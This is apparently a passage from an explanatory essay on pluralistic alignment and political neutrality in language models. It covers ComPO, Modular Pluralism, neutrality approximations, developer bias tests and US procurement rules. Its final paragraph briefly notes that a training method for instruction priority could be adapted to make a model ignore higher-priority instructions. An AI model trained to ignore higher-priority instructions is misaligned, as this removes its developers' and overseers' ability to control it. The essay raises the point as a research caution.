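The researchers trained Llama-2 7B with and without the subreddit names. As a control, they also gave the trained model the name of a random subreddit from the same topic group. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in the real subreddit, so a 50% win rate means no difference.

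| Topic | Right name preferred to no name | Wrong name preferred to right name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

The control shows that the model has learned something about particular forums, beyond any benefit from having a label. A random name from the same topic group can belong to a similar forum, so the control may understate the effect. Still, the effects are modest. When the team trained reward models to predict which comment in a pair had won, adding the subreddit's name improved accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Kumar and colleagues found that the name helps less when the question already reveals the forum.

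Human raters preferred ComPO's answers to those of the model without names by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, but results for history subreddits were mixed. Recruiting enough members of each subreddit proved too hard, so the raters were people with similar backgrounds, and 42% were new to the subreddit they judged. They had to guess what its members would upvote and often disagreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement).

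SPICA, which Park wrote with Quan Ze Chen, KJ Feng and Amy Zhang, adapts a model to a group without retraining it. It retrieves example scenarios and uses the group's feedback on them to guide the model's answer. A survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), contrasts this kind of evidence with demographic labels alone, which can trigger exaggerated associations and give little information about how opinions vary within a group.

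### Who speaks for a community?

Upvotes also hide the range of opinion within a community, because they count only the members who vote and favor the majority of those. Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, so ComPO treats each subreddit as if its members agreed. DPO may make this worse. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that it often skews towards the dominant preferences within a group. Park criticizes aligning models with an "average" human, but ComPO aligns them with an average member of r/Conservative or r/AskWomen. That is probably closer to what many members want, but it still ignores disagreement within each subreddit.

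Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users don't represent the general population, that members with minority views may feel excluded, and that a model tuned to one community can reinforce an echo chamber. They propose, but did not test, combining community preferences with answers that present several values and with controls that users can understand and adjust.

Communities outside Reddit are harder to define. Modular Pluralism's cultural models each cover an entire continent. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality as a stand-in for culture, although nations are political units whose people differ widely.

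They have a deeper objection to data mined from online discussions of culture. The work they cite includes CultureBank, which supplied the text for the continental models. Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop", but online discussions express the belief that Midwesterners say "pop". A model trained on such discussions learns the writers' stereotypes, which can persist after the facts have changed, and misses anything nobody thinks to mention.

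*Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that a badly chosen set of community models could reinforce stereotypes, and that people who belong to several communities pose a further challenge. It responds that developers can add a better or narrower community model without rebuilding the system. The improved match for Nigeria and Kenya is some evidence that the continental text contains more than stereotypes, because the surveys recorded what people there said about their own views, but the improvement was small. Zhou and colleagues would rather choose community boundaries to suit the application. For a health chatbot, for example, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality.

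*Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that hateful fringe groups might seek better representation in a system that can add any community, and that someone could train a community model on their posts. The paper says that anyone who uses the system should make sure the community models "are not specially engineered for malicious purposes". I don't think this is enough, because a model can faithfully represent a hateful forum without special engineering.

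Sorensen and colleagues answer more directly that a model should refuse some requests for steering, such as those for hate speech, and leave unreasonable views out of Overton answers. They admit that choosing what to exclude can be subjective or arbitrary. They argue that showing a range of reasonable views is fairer than giving a single answer, but concede that pluralism "may never be completely neutral".

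## If no model can be politically neutral, what should developers aim for?

In the position paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no method can make a model completely neutral, and then ask what developers should do instead. They define political neutrality as impartiality, or not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Park is the third of the paper's twelve authors, who also include Feng, Sorensen and Tsvetkov.

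### Impossible, or only difficult?

The theoretical case that no model can be neutral comes from philosophy and political science. Placing a model halfway between left and right doesn't make it neutral, because moderation is itself a political position. Silence isn't neutral either, because inaction favours the stronger side, as when outsiders stay out of a war between a strong country and a weak one. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Fisher and colleagues add that nobody could confirm a system was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its designers' intentions are hidden.

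The technical argument that no model can be neutral is that people write the training text and rate the answers, and their biases pass into the model. Models also generate text partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give some slanted answers.

The technical case shows only that neutrality is difficult. The paper calls the complete removal of bias "an unsolved research challenge", so it might still be solved. The theoretical case is stronger, but it depends on what neutrality means. The argument about moderation applies to a model that always takes the middle view, but not to one that describes the left, right and middle views without endorsing any. The argument about inaction holds if neutrality means having equal effects on both sides. But if it means applying the same rules to both, a chatbot that never recommends a candidate is neutral, even though the favourite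 probably still wins.

The argument shows that no system can be neutral in every sense at once, so someone has to choose which sense to aim for, and that is still a serious problem. The paper's procedure for choosing a type of answer classes "Should we have slavery?" as a question with little or no debate, which a model can answer directly. Almost everyone would agree with that classification, but it is a value judgement, and other questions are much harder to classify.

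Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower "neutrality of justification" may be possible, as long as people admit that it too is based on values such as tolerance. Under this kind of neutrality, political principles don't rest on the superiority of one way of life. They also concede that neutrality may be undesirable, because people tend to prefer models that share their views, companies have free speech rights, and covering every side may mean including less reliable information.

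The paper bases its proposal on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An approximation of neutrality is a practice that makes a system less partial in some respect without making it fully neutral. This is a sensible response to the argument that neutrality is impossible, but the paper gives no common measure of how close each practice comes to neutrality.

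### Eight approximations

Four of the paper's approximations apply to a single answer, three to one system's behaviour across many answers, and one to all AI systems together. The table illustrates them with the question "Should gun laws be stricter?"

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to discuss it | The user gets no help |
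| One answer | Avoidance | The model describes current gun laws | This can look like support for them |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model gives the main arguments on each side | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model argues for one side and labels the argument as partisan | The argument may still sway the user |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Every user gets much the same answer | The answer ignores what the user wants |
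| One system | Reflective neutrality | Supporters and opponents each get an answer that fits their politics | It may reinforce their views |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's political leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different chatbots give different answers | Users may be confused, or use only one |

Reasonable pluralism is close to the Overton pluralism used in Modular Pluralism. An approximation of neutrality that works at one level can fail at another. For example, each refusal avoids taking a side, but a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased as a system.

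The paper rates the approximations on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. It defines fairness as impartial treatment of all viewpoints, and also uses it to judge how close each approximation comes to true neutrality. Output transparency, system transparency and reflective neutrality all fail on fairness, so by the paper's own standard they are closer to alternatives to neutrality than to approximations of it.

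### The same answer for everyone?

Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict directly. Let M(x | K) be the model's answer to question x when it has the details K about the user. Uniform neutrality requires

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

for any two sets of details K and L. Reflective neutrality instead gives a user with bias j a model M_j with the same bias. A system can't do both on a question where people with different politics want different answers.

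Uniform neutrality is a weak standard, because a model that gave every user the same left-wing answer about guns would meet it. Fisher and colleagues also apply it to topics, so a model should discuss Donald Trump and Barack Obama in much the same tone. But they accept that individual answers may still be biased. Reflective neutrality avoids imposing one slant on everyone but risks cutting people off from opposing views.

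Much of Park's other work, including ComPO, favours adapting to users, and uniform neutrality leads to the kind of generic answers she criticises. Her example of a traveller to Saudi Arabia suggests a partial solution: a model could adapt to a user's circumstances while keeping its political content constant. It would consider the traveller's gender and sexuality because they affect which precautions are sensible. It would describe a gun law the same way to every voter, since a voter's party doesn't change the law's contents. This approach works less well when someone asks which candidate suits them, because a useful answer depends on their politics.

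Chatbots already adapt their political answers slightly to the user. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users asked the same questions in their own accounts just before the US midterm elections, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's slant without knowing the memory setting. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The analysis is preliminary and the effect is small, but users would struggle to notice it because the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

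### A test of models from early 2025

Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations models use in single answers. They chose a desired response for each type of question and recorded how often each model gave it. The table shows the percentages for four models.

| Question type | Desired response | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting procedures | Direct answer | 88.6 | 93.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
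| Universal rights | Direct answer | 64.6 | 8.3 | 64.6 | 20.8 |
| Harmful questions | Refusal | 100 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 16.7 |
| Political opinions | Several views | 99.3 | 98.0 | 91.9 | 69.1 |
| Conspiracy theories, good faith | Several views | 82.4 | 29.4 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Conspiracy theories, bad faith | Refusal or avoidance | 0 | 17.6 | 0 | 76.5 |

The researchers concluded that GPT-4o came closest to the desired behaviour overall. On political opinions, it almost always presented several views, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in 20.8% of its answers. But GPT-4o never refused or avoided bad-faith questions about conspiracy theories, such as how much longer "they" could keep one secret.

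Newer models have since replaced all four, and the test had weaknesses. The authors chose the desired responses, which they call subjective, so a high score partly measures agreement with them. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. Two people checked a sample of 15 answers per question type and agreed with its labels 75% of the time on average. Agreement was 93% for voting procedures but only 50% for universal rights, so Claude's low score on rights is not reliable.

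The 99.3% figure also seems to rest on fewer answers than the 3,000 political opinion prompts the paper describes, which were made from 150 questions in 20 wordings each. The percentages for these four models all match whole numbers out of 149 (148 for GPT-4o), so the analysis probably counted each question once. This matters because Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in wording can change a model's answers. The label "several views" also doesn't measure balance, since a reply with three paragraphs for one side and one sentence for the other could still get it.

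### Neutrality as a practical goal

Some critics and developers think neutrality is a workable goal. In a 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado argued that models should be neutral on lawful opinions. "Lawful" is a clearer standard than "reasonable", but US law protects almost every opinion, including racist ones that few people would want a chatbot to present as one side of a debate. In a 2025 Stanford study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that prompting models to be neutral made their answers seem more neutral to users. Developers can therefore make models seem more neutral without settling whether true neutrality is possible, although users can miss a real slant.

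Companies have taken a similarly practical approach. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the view that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company wrote roughly 500 questions, approaching each of 100 topics from five political perspectives. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI therefore treats both reflective neutrality and most refusals as bias. Its standard roughly combines reasonable pluralism with uniform neutrality.

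On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means less bias, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than emotionally charged conservative ones. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero, which fits the idea that developers can only approximate neutrality, though the grader may just be strict. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations.

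Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides to test whether models helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), while the others had theirs. Anthropic found that these prompts can noticeably affect the results.

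Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which raises a concern about Anthropic's models grading each other. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of pairs in a smaller sample, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar test. But models can agree because they miss the same things. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes gave credit to replies that looked helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

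By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated news site. With scores this high, the test can hardly show further improvement.

A model can also give even-handed help and still lean strongly to one side when a user demands a choice. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test in which models were told to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

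Two chatbots with opposite leanings are a step towards neutrality through diversity, but they only help people who know about the leanings and consult both. Results also differ between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) compared six models' texts on 107 issues with the positions of Swedish parties. All the models except Grok were usually near the middle. Fisher and colleagues would call the middle a political position too, though fewer users may object to it.

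### US federal rules

The US government set its own standard in July 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to buy models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. So a user can still ask for a conservative or a liberal argument.

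The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, because a model that accidentally picked up its leaning from training data would comply. Breaches are also hard to prove, since outsiders can't easily tell what a developer intended. In practice, the memo relies on documents. Agencies must request the developer's usage policy and a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, and they may also ask for system prompts and bias test results. This is closer to system transparency than to neutrality. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

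The order also shows that a definition of neutrality can be political. It forbids models to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. This example singles out a cause associated with the left. The Office's memo repeats the rule without the example.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" from the contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accurate and objective answers. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. A day later, the Pentagon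 issued contract templates for enforcing the original principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory.

### Who decides?

Under reasonable pluralism, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and John Rawls, the philosopher who supplied the term, deliberately left the term vague. Fisher and colleagues discuss two ways to choose a response. One is a fixed decision tree, which is easy to inspect but builds in its designers' judgements. It also works badly for questions such as "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people disagree about whether the facts are in dispute. The other is to let users vote on responses, which adapts better to unusual questions but favours the majority, as ComPO's upvotes also do.

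The paper's example tree gives a rough idea of which approximation suits which setting. It recommends direct answers to questions about voting procedures, several views on common political debates, and a labelled argument when a user asks for a partisan one. For "Who is the best president?", which has too many possible answers for a balanced overview, it recommends giving partial information or avoiding the question. The experiment measured whether models follow these choices, but not whether the choices serve users well.

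The authors also propose a "political nutrition label". It would show a system's leanings on several scales, such as economic and social questions, and describe its training data and the people who rated its answers. Each country and language would need its own label. A government could require labels, as the United States does for food, but the ruling party could abuse this, for example by demanding a score for how much a model supports the current leader. Independent organisations would be less exposed to political pressure, but they have little money and usually can't force companies to cooperate. Scores also shift with the wording of the questions, so a single mark on a scale would look far more precise than it is.

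### When instructions conflict

A developer may tell a model to present several views while a user tells it to argue for one. Park has also worked on which instructions a model should obey in such conflicts, and her CV lists a Schmidt Sciences grant for this research. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), which she co-wrote, presents a training method meant to make models more controllable when some instructions have priority over others, but someone still has to decide whose instructions come first. The paper also warns that a malicious developer could adapt the method to train a model that consistently ignores higher-priority instructions.
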